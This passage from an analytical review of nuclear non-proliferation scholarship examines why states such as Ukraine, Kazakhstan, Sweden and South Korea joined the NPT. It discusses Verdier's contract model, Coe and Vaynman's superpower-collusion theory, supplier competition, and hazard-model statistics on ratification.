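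Kazakhstan, which also inherited Soviet missiles, tried something similar. Its president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, called it a "temporary" nuclear state, pointing out that nuclear tests had taken place on its soil since 1949, before the treaty's cut-off date of 1967. In April 1992 James Baker, the American secretary of state, told him that the treaty had no such category. Nazarbayev gave way the next month, during a visit to Washington on which he also hoped to sign a deal with the oil company Chevron. Chevron was considering investing $50 billion over 40 years, so Solingen's theory explains his decision at least as well as Budjeryn's.

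Accounts based on payment and pressure explain Ukraine's timing better. The treaty's categories were the same in 1992 as in 1994, but Ukraine joined only after it had won compensation and assurances. Its domestic politics also support these accounts. In June 1993 Leonid Kuchma, then prime minister, argued for keeping 46 of the missiles and declaring Ukraine a temporary nuclear state. He became president in July 1994, and Ukraine joined the treaty five months later. Australia's policy changed when a new government took office, although its alliance had not changed, whereas Ukraine's agreement survived the arrival of a president who had wanted better terms. However, Kuchma had only ever argued for keeping the missiles temporarily, so he did not have to change his mind completely.

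The treaty does more to explain why the United States cared about the weapons. Budjeryn finds that in December 1991 nobody in Washington seriously feared an attack from Ukraine, Belarus or Kazakhstan. The defence secretary, Dick Cheney, and the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, at first welcomed the spread of the weapons outside Russia as protection for the new states' independence. The State Department, however, worried that new nuclear states would damage the NPT, whose members were due to decide in 1995 whether to extend it. The treaty was therefore one source of the pressure that some accounts emphasise, along with money, in explaining Ukraine's disarmament.

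Russian pressure may have delayed the outcome. *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb*, The Strategy Bridge's review of Budjeryn's book, attributes Ukraine's long bargaining to persistent Russian threats and a strong nationalist group in parliament. In early 1992 President Leonid Kravchuk suspended the transfer of shorter-range weapons to Russia, saying he had no guarantee that Russia was destroying them. He resumed it in April after agreeing with President Boris Yeltsin on how to verify their dismantling. It is doubtful that he could have held back much, because the Russian military ran the transfer, and Kravchuk learned that it was complete from journalists' questions during his visit to Washington in May.

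### The Budapest Memorandum after 2014 and 2022

In the memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to threaten or use force against it. These security assurances did not commit anyone to fight for Ukraine. In 1992, Nazarbayev had asked the United States to promise help if anyone attacked Kazakhstan, but he got only the assurances available to every non-nuclear member of the treaty.

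Russia broke its promise in 2014 by annexing Crimea and fuelling a war in eastern Ukraine, and again in February 2022 by invading the rest of the country. Days before the invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine had tried three times since 2014, without success, to convene the consultations the memorandum provides for. After the invasion, Britain and the United States sent weapons and money. They did not send troops to fight, and the memorandum did not oblige them to do so.

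Such an assurance now seems to offer very little protection against the state that gives it. Ukraine's exchange also had a flaw that the American deal with North Korea partly avoided. The parties could deliver fuel in stages as warheads left Ukraine, but Russia had to keep its promise long after the last warhead was gone, when Ukraine had nothing left to withhold.

There is much less evidence that the breach changed other governments' nuclear choices. No state has left the treaty over it. Ukraine itself remained non-nuclear after 2014, although some of its politicians supported acquiring nuclear weapons (Shymanska 2020). Governments may distrust assurances and still not seek nuclear weapons, since most could not build a bomb soon and others have allies. The damage is more likely to appear when someone next asks a threatened country to disarm, because its leaders will probably want troops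 or alliance membership first.

Giacomo (2022) observes in *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* that many people have since asked whether Ukraine was wrong to disarm. In *Was Ukraine's Nuclear Disarmament a Blunder?*, Budjeryn (2016) accepts that Russia's breach of its assurances harmed the non-proliferation regime but calls the usual story of the trade facile. Ukraine had no working deterrent to hand over, and to get one it would have had to take control of the weapons and maintain them against the wishes of both Russia and the United States. Still, it had a missile factory and a large stock of warheads, and by disarming it lost the chance to try to build a deterrent from them.

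### American power behind coalitions and norms

Someone who favours coercion as an explanation can reply that all these domestic explanations depend on American power. Solingen's outward-looking leaders avoid the bomb partly because they would lose loans and trade, and the United States can withhold some of these, as it threatened to do to South Korea. In Rublee's theory, the country whose example or approval matters may well be the United States. Whitlam could take a relaxed view of China because Australia was allied with the United States.

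This reply is strongest against Solingen, whose theory needs someone to punish proliferators economically. It is weaker against Hymans, because Whitlam ratified the treaty while asserting Australia's independence from Washington, and he condemned Nixon's bombing of North Vietnam within weeks of taking office. Gorton had resisted the treaty, though his government was closer to the United States.

American power also cannot easily explain the differences among the Soviet successor states Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, because the United States made the same basic demand of all three. Belarus needed no coercion, Kazakhstan gave up its claim to nuclear status within months, and Ukraine bargained until the end of 1994.

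## A contract model: one treaty, side deals and exclusion

Verdier's formal model helps explain why Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine held out for such different terms. It treats the superpowers as buyers of every other state's right to build nuclear weapons. They can offer every state the same terms in a treaty, negotiate with states one at a time, or leave some states out. The model treats inducement and coercion as parts of one design, since a superpower can either improve its offer or make refusal more painful.

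### The conditions for joining and for complying

The model starts with two rival states, each able to build a bomb. Let *z* be the value of the weapon in their rivalry, which is also the compliance cost of renouncing it. Let *c* be the cost of building it. A state that arms alone gets *z* − *c*, and its unarmed rival gets −*z*. If both arm, each gets −*c*, and if neither does, each gets 0. When *z* is larger than *c*, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by arming, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither armed than if both did.

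The superpowers now propose a contract. A state that joins and appears to comply receives a reward, *a*, while a state that stays out suffers a sanction, *d*. A member caught cheating loses the reward and suffers a different sanction, *s*. Cheating goes undetected with probability *q*.

Suppose the rival has joined and disarmed. A state that does the same gets *a*, while one that stays out and builds the bomb gets *z* − *c* − *d*. It will join if *a* is at least that large. The superpowers have no reason to pay more than they must, so:

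*a* = *z* − *c* − *d*

A state might also join and then cheat. It would gain *z* − *c* from the weapon, keep the reward with probability *q*, and suffer *s* with probability 1 − *q*. It complies only if:

*a* ≥ *z* − *c* + *qa* − (1 − *q*)*s*

Rearranging gives (1 − *q*)(*a* + *s*) ≥ *z* − *c*. In words, what a cheat can expect to lose through getting caught must be at least as large as its gain from the weapon. Putting in the value of *a* from above, and again taking the smallest sanction that works, gives:

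*s* = (*z* − *c*)*q*/(1 − *q*) + *d*

If *z* = 5, *c* = 2, *d* = 1 and cheating has an even chance of going undetected (*q* = 1/2), the reward is 2 and the sanction for cheating is 4. If worse inspections raise *q* to 3/4, the reward stays at 2 but the sanction has to rise to 10.

The formula for punishing cheats includes *d*, the sanction for staying out, because a state that joined mainly to escape a sanction receives little as a member and so has little to lose if inspectors catch it. If the superpowers raise *d* from 1 to 2 in the original example, they can cut the reward from 2 to 1, but *s* has to rise from 4 to 5. Verdier gives a somewhat different reason, that harsher pressure brings in states with higher compliance costs, which are harder to deter from cheating. That is also plausible, but the formula holds *z* fixed, so the smaller reward must drive the result. South Korea fits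 both explanations. Canada got it to ratify by threatening to withhold a reactor, and the United States then had to make further threats to stop its weapons programme.

Because one of the three incentives is redundant, *d* can take any value between zero and *z* − *c*. All three appear together only if a unit of reward burdens the superpowers exactly as much as a unit of both threats combined. If the threats were a smaller burden, the superpowers would use threats alone, and if they were a greater burden, nobody would threaten outsiders. Verdier suggests that this balance reflects an unresolved debate over rewards and threats, in which different interest groups have opposite stakes. That may be right, but it means he assumes a mixture of inducement and coercion rather than explaining it. We therefore cannot use the model to determine which mattered more in Italy or Japan.

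### One price or many

The model is more useful on why the superpowers would want both a treaty and side deals. Keep *c* = 2 and *d* = 1, and suppose there are six states with *z* running from 3 to 8. The rewards they need run from 0 to 5. Each agreement, large or small, costs the superpowers 3 to negotiate and maintain. A treaty has to give all its members the same reward, so that reward must be enough for the most reluctant of them. Counting only rewards and agreement costs, the superpowers face these choices:

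| States in the common treaty | Rewards under the treaty | Rewards in side deals | Cost of agreements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15 | 18 | 33 |
| The two easiest | 2 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| The three easiest | 6 | 12 | 12 | 30 |
| The four easiest | 12 | 9 | 9 | 30 |
| The five easiest | 20 | 5 | 6 | 31 |
| All six | 30 | 0 | 3 | 33 |

A single treaty for every state gives out 30 in rewards when 15 would have been enough. The other 15 is wasted on states that would have joined for less. Thompson and Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, which presents a later and more general version of the model, calls this waste the member surplus. The original article gives Saint Lucia as an example of a state that would stay non-nuclear even if it had to pay to do so. Six separate deals avoid the surplus but cost 18 to negotiate and maintain.

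Adding a state to the treaty saves the 3 that a separate deal with it would cost, but raises each existing member's reward by 1. Adding a third member therefore costs 2 and is worthwhile. Adding a fourth costs 3, which equals the saving, so the total cost is the same whether the treaty has three members or four.

The superpowers can also leave out a state whose side deal costs more than its renunciation is worth to them. The side deals for the three hardest states cost 6, 7 and 8, including the agreement itself. If each renunciation were worth 7.5 to the superpowers, they would leave out the state with *z* = 8 and impose the sanction *d* on it, provided doing so cost them less than the 0.5 they saved.

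This reasoning is a good explanation for why the NPT contains no security guarantee. A guarantee strong enough to satisfy West Germany, if written into the treaty, would have gone to Mexico and Fiji as well. Verdier argues that the nuclear powers therefore had to offer guarantees through separate alliances. For the same reason, Thompson and Verdier expect the common part of any such arrangement to be shallow. Article IV is shallow, since it leaves the exchange of equipment and knowledge unspecified.

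### Where the ten states fall

Verdier sorts actual states as the model suggests:

| Route | His examples |
|---|---|
| Joined on the treaty's own terms | Mexico, Sweden, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal, Morocco |
| Needed a side deal or a specific threat | Most NATO and Soviet-bloc countries, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Taiwan, Egypt, Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan |
| Stayed out, for decades or permanently | India, Israel, Pakistan, Brazil, Argentina, Chile, Cuba, Algeria; also North Korea, which joined and left |

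Mexico fits the model well because it had almost nothing to give up. Ukraine also fits well, as it bargained for fuel, money and assurances that other members did not get. West Germany fits too, although most of the American assurances made compliance less burdensome without adding a new reward.

Sweden is the best-known example of a state that joined on the treaty's terms, but Erlander's reasoning does not fit the model. He said that Sweden's choice would depend on whether West Germany got the bomb. In the model, a state needs the same reward whether or not its rival arms. If the rival arms, joining yields *a* − *z* and staying out yields −*c* − *d*, and setting these equal again gives *a* = *z* − *c* − *d*.

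Italy is hard to fit into the model for a different reason. Side deals in the model adjust the reward and the punishment for cheating to each state, but every outsider faces the same *d*. American officials aimed their hints about fuel and credit at Italy in particular, to make staying out look worse. Australia is hard to fit because the model gives each country a single fixed *z*, but the government's view of what the bomb was worth changed between Gorton and Whitlam, while its alliance with the United States hardly changed.

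The model fits South Korea and Taiwan worst. In its solution, every state that accepts the contract also complies, because the superpowers have set *s* high enough in advance. Both governments joined and worked on weapons anyway. Verdier cites the American threats over South Korea's reprocessing plant as an example of a side deal, but the United States made them after ratification, so they are better evidence that the original punishment for cheating was too weak or too uncertain. Taiwan ratified as early as the easy cases, apparently without a new reward, when its weapons programme was probably under way.

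North Korea joined through a Soviet side deal, cheated, negotiated another deal and left, so it has taken every route except joining on the treaty's terms alone. South Africa is even harder to classify. The article credits American bilateral diplomacy with an important role in its disarmament, lists it among the states that stayed out, and later includes it with countries that joined in the 1990s without incentives beyond those the treaty offered or implied. Its compliance cost may have fallen over time, but then a state's classification depends a good deal on the year chosen.

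Inferring a state's compliance costs from the way it joined is also somewhat circular. Verdier avoids this in his statistical tests by measuring rivalry and wealth independently of how states joined. He finds that states with long-standing rivals ratified more slowly.

### One buyer, known prices and believable threats

The model treats the nuclear powers as a single player and leaves out how they managed to cooperate. Even the United States is hard to treat as a single player, because Nixon was advising Japan to take its time while the State Department wanted it to ratify. Cooperation between the superpowers was also a problem. Maddux and Macdonald (2017), in *Article Review Forum 68*, discuss Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that Washington and Moscow had to collude to share the burden of enforcement and to avoid being exploited by each other.

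Other suppliers could also undermine the terms. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that more sellers enter the market and compete when no cartel regulates nuclear transfers. A state that can buy elsewhere has less to fear from *d*. Verdier accepts that this happened between 1977 and 1991, when the suppliers fell out and their group did not meet for thirteen years.

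His account of that period is hard to reconcile with his algebra, in which the superpowers admit more states when outsiders become harder to punish, so that fewer are left to punish. Yet he predicts that more states will stay out, because the old rewards no longer suffice. That is reasonable if the superpowers don't raise the rewards, and he says they failed to. But the model assumes that the superpowers choose the best available terms, and they kept poor ones for fourteen years.

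Everyone in the model also knows every state's *z* and *c*. Thompson and Verdier concede that side deals stop working without this knowledge, because each state will claim to be the most reluctant one worth including. In the example, if six states all claimed *z* = 8, separate deals would cost 48, compared with 33 for one treaty. Governments did have reason to exaggerate, as the Swedish and West German warnings to Washington suggest. The superpowers made side deals anyway, so either they could judge their allies' costs fairly well or they overpaid.

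The chance of cheating undetected, *q*, is also a fixed number that everyone knows. Bas and Coe use a more realistic model in which one state watches another's weapons programme imperfectly over time. Chance affects both when the programme advances and when the observer finds out, which can lead to a surprise bomb or a mistaken preventive war. Neither can happen in the contract model, where the right *s* deters all cheating.

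A more serious problem is whether anyone would impose *s* or *d*. Verdier assumes that all threats are believable and that making them lowers the superpowers' payoffs, since otherwise they could threaten something dreadful at no loss to themselves. He also says the incentives closely mirror the treaty's text, including a threat to refer cheats to the UN Security Council. Koremenos (2014), by contrast, uses the NPT as an example of a treaty that omits punishment provisions, and suggests such omissions may be deliberate. *Enforcement* (2022), a study of how states punish violations, finds that they often do so but always at their own discretion. In practice, then, *s* depended on who cheated and who wanted to act.

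The same goes for *d*. Excluded states are supposed to suffer for staying out, but the Carter administration exempted India from sanctions, and the United States kept up full military aid to Pakistan until 1990, as Verdier himself reports. A review in Maddux and Macdonald's forum quotes Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, on American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme: "we will now set that aside for the time being". The United States put Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan ahead of those objections.

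### Rivals outside the contract

Verdier pairs each state with a single rival and admits that this ignores cases like Chile, which worried about both Argentina and Brazil. A bigger problem is that some states' main rivals were nuclear powers that the treaty allowed to keep their weapons. West Germany faced the Soviet Union, and Taiwan faced China.

Compared with having no treaty, the same contract can benefit one member and coerce another. Suppose *z* = 5, *c* = 2 and *d* = 1. Two rivals that both join end up with 2 each, whereas without any contract both would have armed and ended up with −2. A state whose rival keeps the bomb accepts the same reward of 2 but ends up with −3. If it would otherwise have built its own bomb, it is worse off than if nobody had proposed the treaty, by exactly the sanction *d*.

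The model leaves out disarmament by the nuclear powers, which would change this result. The reward in the model comes from Article V, on the peaceful uses of nuclear explosions, which played no visible part in the decisions of Italy, Japan or South Korea. At the end of the article, Verdier argues that the superpowers could not have used disarmament to persuade states to join. Their guarantees to allies depended on their nuclear weapons, so giving up the weapons to bring in India would have put West Germany's or Japan's membership in doubt.

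Another reason disarmament works badly as a reward in a contract like this is that states that stay out would benefit from it too, so it does little to make joining more attractive than refusing. That may help explain why no clear case has turned up in which disarmament decided a ratification.

Leaving disarmament out is harder to defend if the question is whether members remain willing to carry out the treaty. BASIC, a London research group, argues that the treaty's legitimacy rests on each side matching the other's concessions with measurable progress. It considers this hard to sustain since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. The argument that guarantees require nuclear weapons may satisfy a government under American protection, but it offers nothing to Mexico, which joined without such a guarantee and had asked for disarmament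 in the treaty.

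## Joint American and Soviet pressure on third states

Verdier's model treats the United States and the Soviet Union as a single buyer of other states' right to build the bomb, although the two were rivals. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, try to explain how the rivals came to act together. The paper calls this collusion rather than cooperation because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at other states' expense.

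### Why each superpower needed the other

A superpower may welcome an ally's bomb because it also threatens the superpower's rival. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers could have promoted a treaty in the 1950s, but that until well into the 1960s each saw advantages in letting some of its clients have nuclear weapons. Eisenhower's administration, for example, began sharing nuclear technology within NATO. Leopoldo Nuti recalls in Maddux and Macdonald's review forum that by 1960 a congressional committee inspecting American bases in Europe had found US control over its own weapons dangerously weak.

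France tested a nuclear bomb in 1960 and acted increasingly independently within NATO. China tested one in 1964, after falling out with the Soviet Union, which had helped its nuclear programme in the 1950s. Coe and Vaynman think both superpowers learned from this to worry more about the trouble a nuclear-armed ally could cause inside its own alliance. The lesson took time, and *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and Its Discontents* (Dalton 2026) describes contentious debates in Washington after the two tests over whether to stop all further proliferation, limit it to a few allies, or learn to live with many nuclear states.

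An example with invented numbers shows why a change of mind was not enough. Suppose each superpower has one ally that wants the bomb. The bomb would benefit the ally's protector by 4 and harm the rival superpower by 5. Stopping the ally would harm the protector by 3, because it would have to quarrel with the ally and reassure it. Let *t* be the trouble that a nuclear-armed ally causes its protector.

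| What a superpower and its rival do | Result for the first superpower if *t* = 1 | Result if *t* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both tolerate their allies' bombs | −2 | −4 |
| Both stop their allies | −3 | −3 |
| It tolerates, the rival stops its ally | 3 | 1 |
| It stops its ally, the rival tolerates | −8 | −8 |

When *t* is 1, the superpowers would rather both tolerate the bombs than both stop them, but when *t* rises to 3, they would rather both stop them. Even then, each does best if it indulges its ally while the other restrains its own, and worst if it restrains its ally while the other does not. So neither will restrain its ally unless it expects the other to do the same.

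A holdout can also resist pressure if the other superpower offers to protect it. In the calculation for West Germany, the ally complied when a threat cut its chance of protection from 0.9 to 0.4. If the rival superpower might protect it instead, its chance falls only to 0.7. Its expected loss from refusing is then 2, less than the 3 it would lose by giving up the bomb, so it refuses.

### Why most states have to comply willingly

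Even together, the superpowers could not have coerced every state. Suppose 20 states can build a bomb. Four want one whatever the others do, and the other 16 would rather go without as long as no more than two states arm. If nobody intervenes, the four arm and the 16 follow, leaving the superpowers with 20 states to restrain. If the superpowers stop two of the four at the start, the 16 comply willingly. Restraining two states is feasible, and the number stays at two because the 16 expect the superpowers to restrain those two.

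This is how Coe and Vaynman combine the grand bargain with coercion, but their bargain differs from the one in official speeches. According to Julia Macdonald's summary of their article, most states joined because they preferred a world with few nuclear states, so they mainly gained each other's restraint. That is easier to believe than that they joined to get reactors. In *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), a set of reviews of archival work on the treaty's origins, Francis Gavin doubts that either superpower took Articles IV and VI very seriously.

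Sweden fits this theory much better than it fits Verdier's model. Erlander had tied Sweden's choice to West Germany's, and if he meant what he said, pressure on West Germany helped bring in Sweden without anyone having to threaten it.

Argentina and Brazil show that rivals can sometimes exercise nuclear restraint without the superpowers' involvement. Tatiana Coutto's research, which Eliza Gheorghe discusses in the same forum, attributes their restraint to trust they built through bilateral nuclear arrangements while both were outside the treaty. This is only one case, and neither country faced a nuclear-armed neighbour, so it isn't clear that South Korea or Taiwan could have done the same.

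### The evidence on each side

The negotiations support Coe and Vaynman well, from the identical drafts to the joint resistance to Mexico's amendments.

Coe and Vaynman write that after 1968 the superpowers responded together to suspicious nuclear activity, pressed other states to accept the treaty, and refused help or reassurance to governments that wanted the bomb. They also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and found support for their theory. Such data could understate collusion by missing private warnings or governments that gave up their plans before anyone reacted. They could also overstate it, because two governments may react alike for separate reasons. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, would both have opposed a West German bomb without any understanding between them.

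In at least one holdout, West Germany, Egon Bahr privately worried about opposing both East and West. His worry is close to what the theory predicts, although he was describing his country's position rather than a joint American and Soviet threat.

There is less evidence that Moscow restrained its own allies. The best case is North Korea, mainly because Moscow held back or changed nuclear aid after the American protest of 1983, and less because of the reactor offer. This is about the closest the record comes to showing one superpower restraining an ally at the other's request. Gheorghe complains that the archival studies she reviews do not follow Soviet thinking about Article IV, which leaves the extent of coordination uncertain.

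Soviet conduct towards India was less consistent. The historian Balazs Szalontai, whose work Nuti summarises, found that India's criticism of the treaty irritated Moscow in 1967 and 1968, partly because it might encourage West Germany to resist. Yet the Soviet Union did not criticise India's nuclear test in 1974. India was a useful counterweight to China, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan Moscow was willing to tolerate an Indian attack on Pakistan's nuclear plants.

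### Fear of West Germany and of Soviet missiles

Nuti accepts that the superpowers colluded but disagrees about why. He argues that while the United States was largely safe from a Soviet nuclear strike, it could risk sharing weapons to strengthen NATO. Once the Soviet Union could hit American territory, preventing a war became more important than pleasing allies, and Washington wanted central control over the West's nuclear weapons. Both governments drew the same lesson from the crises over Berlin and Cuba. In his view, non-proliferation was partly a product of this wider effort to stabilise Europe, and the quarrels with France and China were at most a secondary cause.

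Szalontai adds that Moscow's main concern was always Germany. In one of his documents, a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations says that the treaty was "directed against" West Germany. The diplomat thought a West German bomb would bring the danger of a third world war, whereas an Indian or Pakistani one would cause no serious international tension.

The two explanations of American policy are compatible. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, a war that France started could reach them too. That made a French bomb more worrying to Washington, so the missiles would themselves have raised *t*. The dates suggest that the French bomb alone was not enough to make the United States drop its plan for a shared NATO fleet. Kennedy was still pressing for the fleet in 1963, three years after the French test, and Johnson gave it up only after China's test.

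Nuti's point about Germany is harder to answer, but fear of West Germany explains why Moscow wanted a treaty better than it explains why Moscow kept promoting it. If Moscow mainly wanted to bind West Germany, it should have lost interest once it had succeeded. Its silence over India's test seems to fit this, and Szalontai attributes the silence partly to West Germany's having already ratified. West Germany actually ratified a year after the test, but its parliament had approved the treaty by the time of the test, so Moscow could regard the matter as nearly settled. Yet Soviet diplomats went on pressing Italy in 1975 and North Korea in the 1980s.

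### Did one superpower enforce the treaty better than two?

Coe and Vaynman built their theory for a world with two superpowers. In her 2019 article on the nuclear market, Gheorghe argues that a single dominant power is best able to stop proliferation, two are less able, and several are least able. Intense rivalry makes stopping it harder still, because each great power then needs its friends too much to punish them.

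During the Cold War, the United States tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building nuclear weapons. When that failed, it asked them to keep their weapons hidden and not to test them, according to research by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller that Maddux and Macdonald's reviewers discuss. India, South Africa and Pakistan developed nuclear devices between the treaty's entry into force and 1991. Only North Korea has done so since. Nuti thinks American non-proliferation policy became prominent after the Cold War because the United States had no other urgent priorities.

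This comparison makes the later period look better than it should. Fewer governments were trying to build a bomb by 1991, partly because of pressure the United States had applied earlier. The end of the Cold War also gave North Korea a reason to want a bomb, since it lost its Soviet protector. And the United States was not always firm, even when it was dominant. After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration made a nuclear deal with India, which had never joined the treaty.

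The United States was not acting alone. Russia helped negotiate the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme and supported UN sanctions on North Korea. Macdonald asks how long one superpower would be willing or able to keep paying for enforcement. One might reply to Gheorghe that the decades after 1991 went fairly well because rivalry was low and the other powers were still helping, which is close to her second condition.

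Bell et al. (2023) credit the United States with many non-proliferation successes, including sanctions and leverage over civilian nuclear programmes, and collaboration with the Soviet Union is only one of them. Collaboration seems to have been a similarly small factor for the ten states here. When Taiwan and South Korea looked for a way around American pressure, they went to companies in France, Belgium and the Netherlands, not to Moscow.

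### Competing suppliers and the London group

Gheorghe also argues that the more of these suppliers there are, the more easily a buyer can play them off against each other, unless they agree on common limits. The buyer may end up with a bomb, or with enough technology to hedge. Suppose a sale earns a supplier 2, and the resulting proliferation harms every supplier by 3. A sole supplier will refuse. If a second country is ready to sell, the first loses 2 by refusing and suffers the harm of 3 anyway.

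Collusion between the superpowers does not solve this problem, because some of the sellers are their allies. In 1975 West Germany, which had recently joined the treaty, agreed to sell nuclear technology to Brazil, which had not joined. West Germany later resisted the Carter administration's pressure to cancel the deal. The Americans had commercial interests too. John Krige, another historian whose work Gheorghe reviews, describes how they used bilateral leverage to keep Britain from challenging their lead in centrifuge technology.

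After India's test, the main exporters formed an informal group in London to try to agree on limits on nuclear exports. Its seven original members were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. Siracusa's *Eight Pillars of the Nuclear Non-proliferation Regime* dates the group to 1974, though its members first met in 1975. It later became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

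France was the difficult exporter. It had not joined the treaty, and if the others had restricted their sales without it, they would have lost customers to it. According to William Burr's research, as Gheorghe summarises it, Kissinger worked to bring France in, which meant settling for rules that even the most reluctant exporter would accept. The guidelines called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants but did not ban such sales. They also did not require a buyer to put its entire nuclear programme under safeguards, a condition the group adopted only in 1992.

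France was willing to let South Korea cancel its reprocessing plant, which also casts doubt on how much commercial rivalry explains. Prestige and a wish for independence from Washington may have mattered as much as market share. But Gheorghe's main point still holds, since Canada could make ratification a condition of supply only because its customers had no better supplier.

### Washington, Moscow and Beijing since 2018

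China joined the treaty in 1992, so any similar understanding would now need the United States, Russia and China. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, thought the near-term prospects for American nuclear cooperation with either Russia or China were very dim, but saw no reason to think they would stay that way forever.

*Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (Petrovics, 2026), a Quincy Institute brief, describes how the earlier cooperation broke down. The United States left the Iran agreement in 2018. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia came to depend on weapons from Iran and North Korea and stopped helping to restrain their nuclear programmes. China has called since 2018 for relief from the sanctions on North Korea, and it has become one of the largest buyers of Iranian oil.

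This closely resembles the first stage of Coe and Vaynman's theory, in which each power excuses its own friends because it needs them. Some people see the same change in Washington. *Friendly Proliferation* (Chevreuil 2026) reports that the old exchange of American protection for nuclear renunciation has been under re-examination since Donald Trump's first administration. The PIR Center, a Russian institute, points to AUKUS, the pact under which Australia is to get nuclear-powered submarines, as a sign that the United States may overlook its friends' nuclear advances. As a Russian institute, the center has an interest in making this claim, and the pact provides submarine reactors rather than nuclear weapons.

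Petrovics still thinks cooperation serves all three powers. She argues that if Russia and China keep protecting Iran and North Korea, American allies near Russian and Chinese borders may build nuclear weapons, which Russia and China would find worse than restraining their partners. Her argument resembles Nuti's account of the 1960s, with Japan, South Korea or Poland in West Germany's place. She also notes that the superpowers reached many of their earlier agreements, including the treaty, at times of high tension.

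During the Cold War, Moscow could count on Washington to restrain West Germany, which depended on American troops. If American protection becomes less certain, Washington will have less power to restrain its allies, and Beijing will have less to gain from a bargain with it. China could also make cheating harder to punish by sheltering a state that the United States and Russia had agreed to press. Petrovics recommended starting small, with crisis hotlines and a one-year extension of New START, but the treaty expired the month after her brief appeared.

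## What the statistics say about who ratified and when

Historians have studied most of the ten states because those states were reluctant to join or had weapons programmes, so the ten may be a poor guide to the treaty's other members. Statistical studies cover nearly every country. They usually use a hazard model, which estimates how a factor changes the chance that a state that has not yet ratified will do so in a given year. Each state stays in the data until it ratifies, so the estimates reflect slow ratifiers and permanent holdouts as well as quick ratifiers.

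*Leaders and laggards* (2004), a working paper by Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar that Way presented at McGill University, considers a wide range of economic, security and political motives for ratifying, according to O'Mahoney. Some of these motives work in combination. For example, a defence pact should matter most to a state that feels threatened by its neighbours. Advanced industry should slow ratification because it makes a bomb easier to build, but an industrial country that also needs a lot of energy has more to gain from foreign reactors and fuel. Italy and Japan were in this position in 1974.

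### Verdier's estimates

Verdier ran several versions of a hazard model. His main estimates cover 157 countries and exclude the five recognised nuclear powers. Because 151 of the 157 ratified, the results mostly show how long states took to do so. The figures for aid, wealth and population show the effect of a one standard deviation increase, a measure of how much countries typically differ from the average.

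| Factor | Yearly rate of ratification |
|---|---|
| Enduring rivalry with another state | 41% lower |
| Superpower defence guarantee, outside the Rio Pact | 71% higher |
| Membership of the Rio Pact, the 1947 defence treaty of the Americas | 57% lower |
| More American aid per person | 4% higher |
| More national income per person | 35% lower |
| Larger population | 23% lower |
| The years 1991–2002 | 131% higher |
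| The years 1977–91, in a separate test | 50% lower |

These percentages multiply the yearly chance of ratifying. Suppose an ordinary state has a 10 per cent chance each year, which means 41 per cent ratify within five years. An enduring rivalry, meaning at least six militarised disputes with the same state over twenty years, cuts the yearly chance to about 6 per cent and the five-year share to 26 per cent. A superpower's guarantee raises them to 17 per cent and 61 per cent. A state with both has a yearly chance of about 10 per cent again. This fits Verdier's contract model rather well, since a side deal in that model is meant to offset a heavy compliance burden.

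However, the figure for guarantees is less reliable than it looks. Verdier's first version did not treat the Rio Pact separately, and its coefficient implies an increase of only 36 per cent, which is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. When he separated the pact, the increase was about 99 per cent in two versions and 71 per cent in the last. He made this change after examining the data to find out why the first result was weak, and his only explanation for the Latin American exception is a "love-hate relation" with the United States.

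Rio Pact members also appear to count as having an American guarantee. If so, the two effects together put them about a quarter below states with no guarantee. Yet four of the six countries Verdier names as quick ratifiers (Mexico, Ecuador, Peru and Bolivia) belonged to the pact. The Treaty of Tlatelolco gave Latin American governments another way to renounce nuclear weapons, which may have made the NPT less urgent for some of them, though Mexico promptly joined both.

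American aid made little difference to how quickly states ratified, and it is unclear whether it sped up ratification or slowed it. In the first three versions of Verdier's model, states that received more aid ratified more slowly. The relationship reversed when he dropped a variable for democracy, which he says overlapped with aid. But dropping it also added fifteen countries to the sample, and they may have caused the reversal.

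Verdier expected richer and larger countries to ratify more slowly because they could more easily afford a bomb. Richer countries may also have ratified more slowly because they had nuclear industries to protect from intrusive inspections. West Germany, Italy and Japan had this concern, which would have delayed ratification even in a country with no interest in a bomb.

The number of states that had already ratified had no clear effect, which Verdier takes as evidence against the idea that governments join to conform. This is a weak test of peer pressure, because his type of model compares states that have waited equally long. If those states also began waiting in the same year, the number of earlier ratifiers is the same for all of them, so the test depends on states that began in different years, mostly those that became independent after 1968. The test also gives every ratifier the same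 weight, though a government presumably cares more about some countries than others.

States ratified roughly 50 per cent faster when powerful neighbours had already done so, although the evidence is borderline. Verdier included neighbours because he expected states to be unwilling to disarm before their rivals, as Erlander was in Sweden, but regional peer pressure would produce the same pattern.

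Verdier's comparisons between periods also depend on states that began waiting in different years. To test whether the quarrel among suppliers slowed ratification in 1977–91, he replaced his variable for 1991–2002 with one for the earlier period, reasoning that the later years coincided with the suppliers' recovery. Those years also coincided with the end of the Cold War, so the regression cannot show which of the two mattered.

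Verdier compares 1977–91 with years that include 1975 and 1976, when American and Canadian officials were pressing governments to ratify. O'Mahoney warns that studies may credit other factors if they leave out how much suppliers were willing to sacrifice for non-proliferation. No variable in Verdier's table measures this willingness directly.

### What a defence guarantee measures

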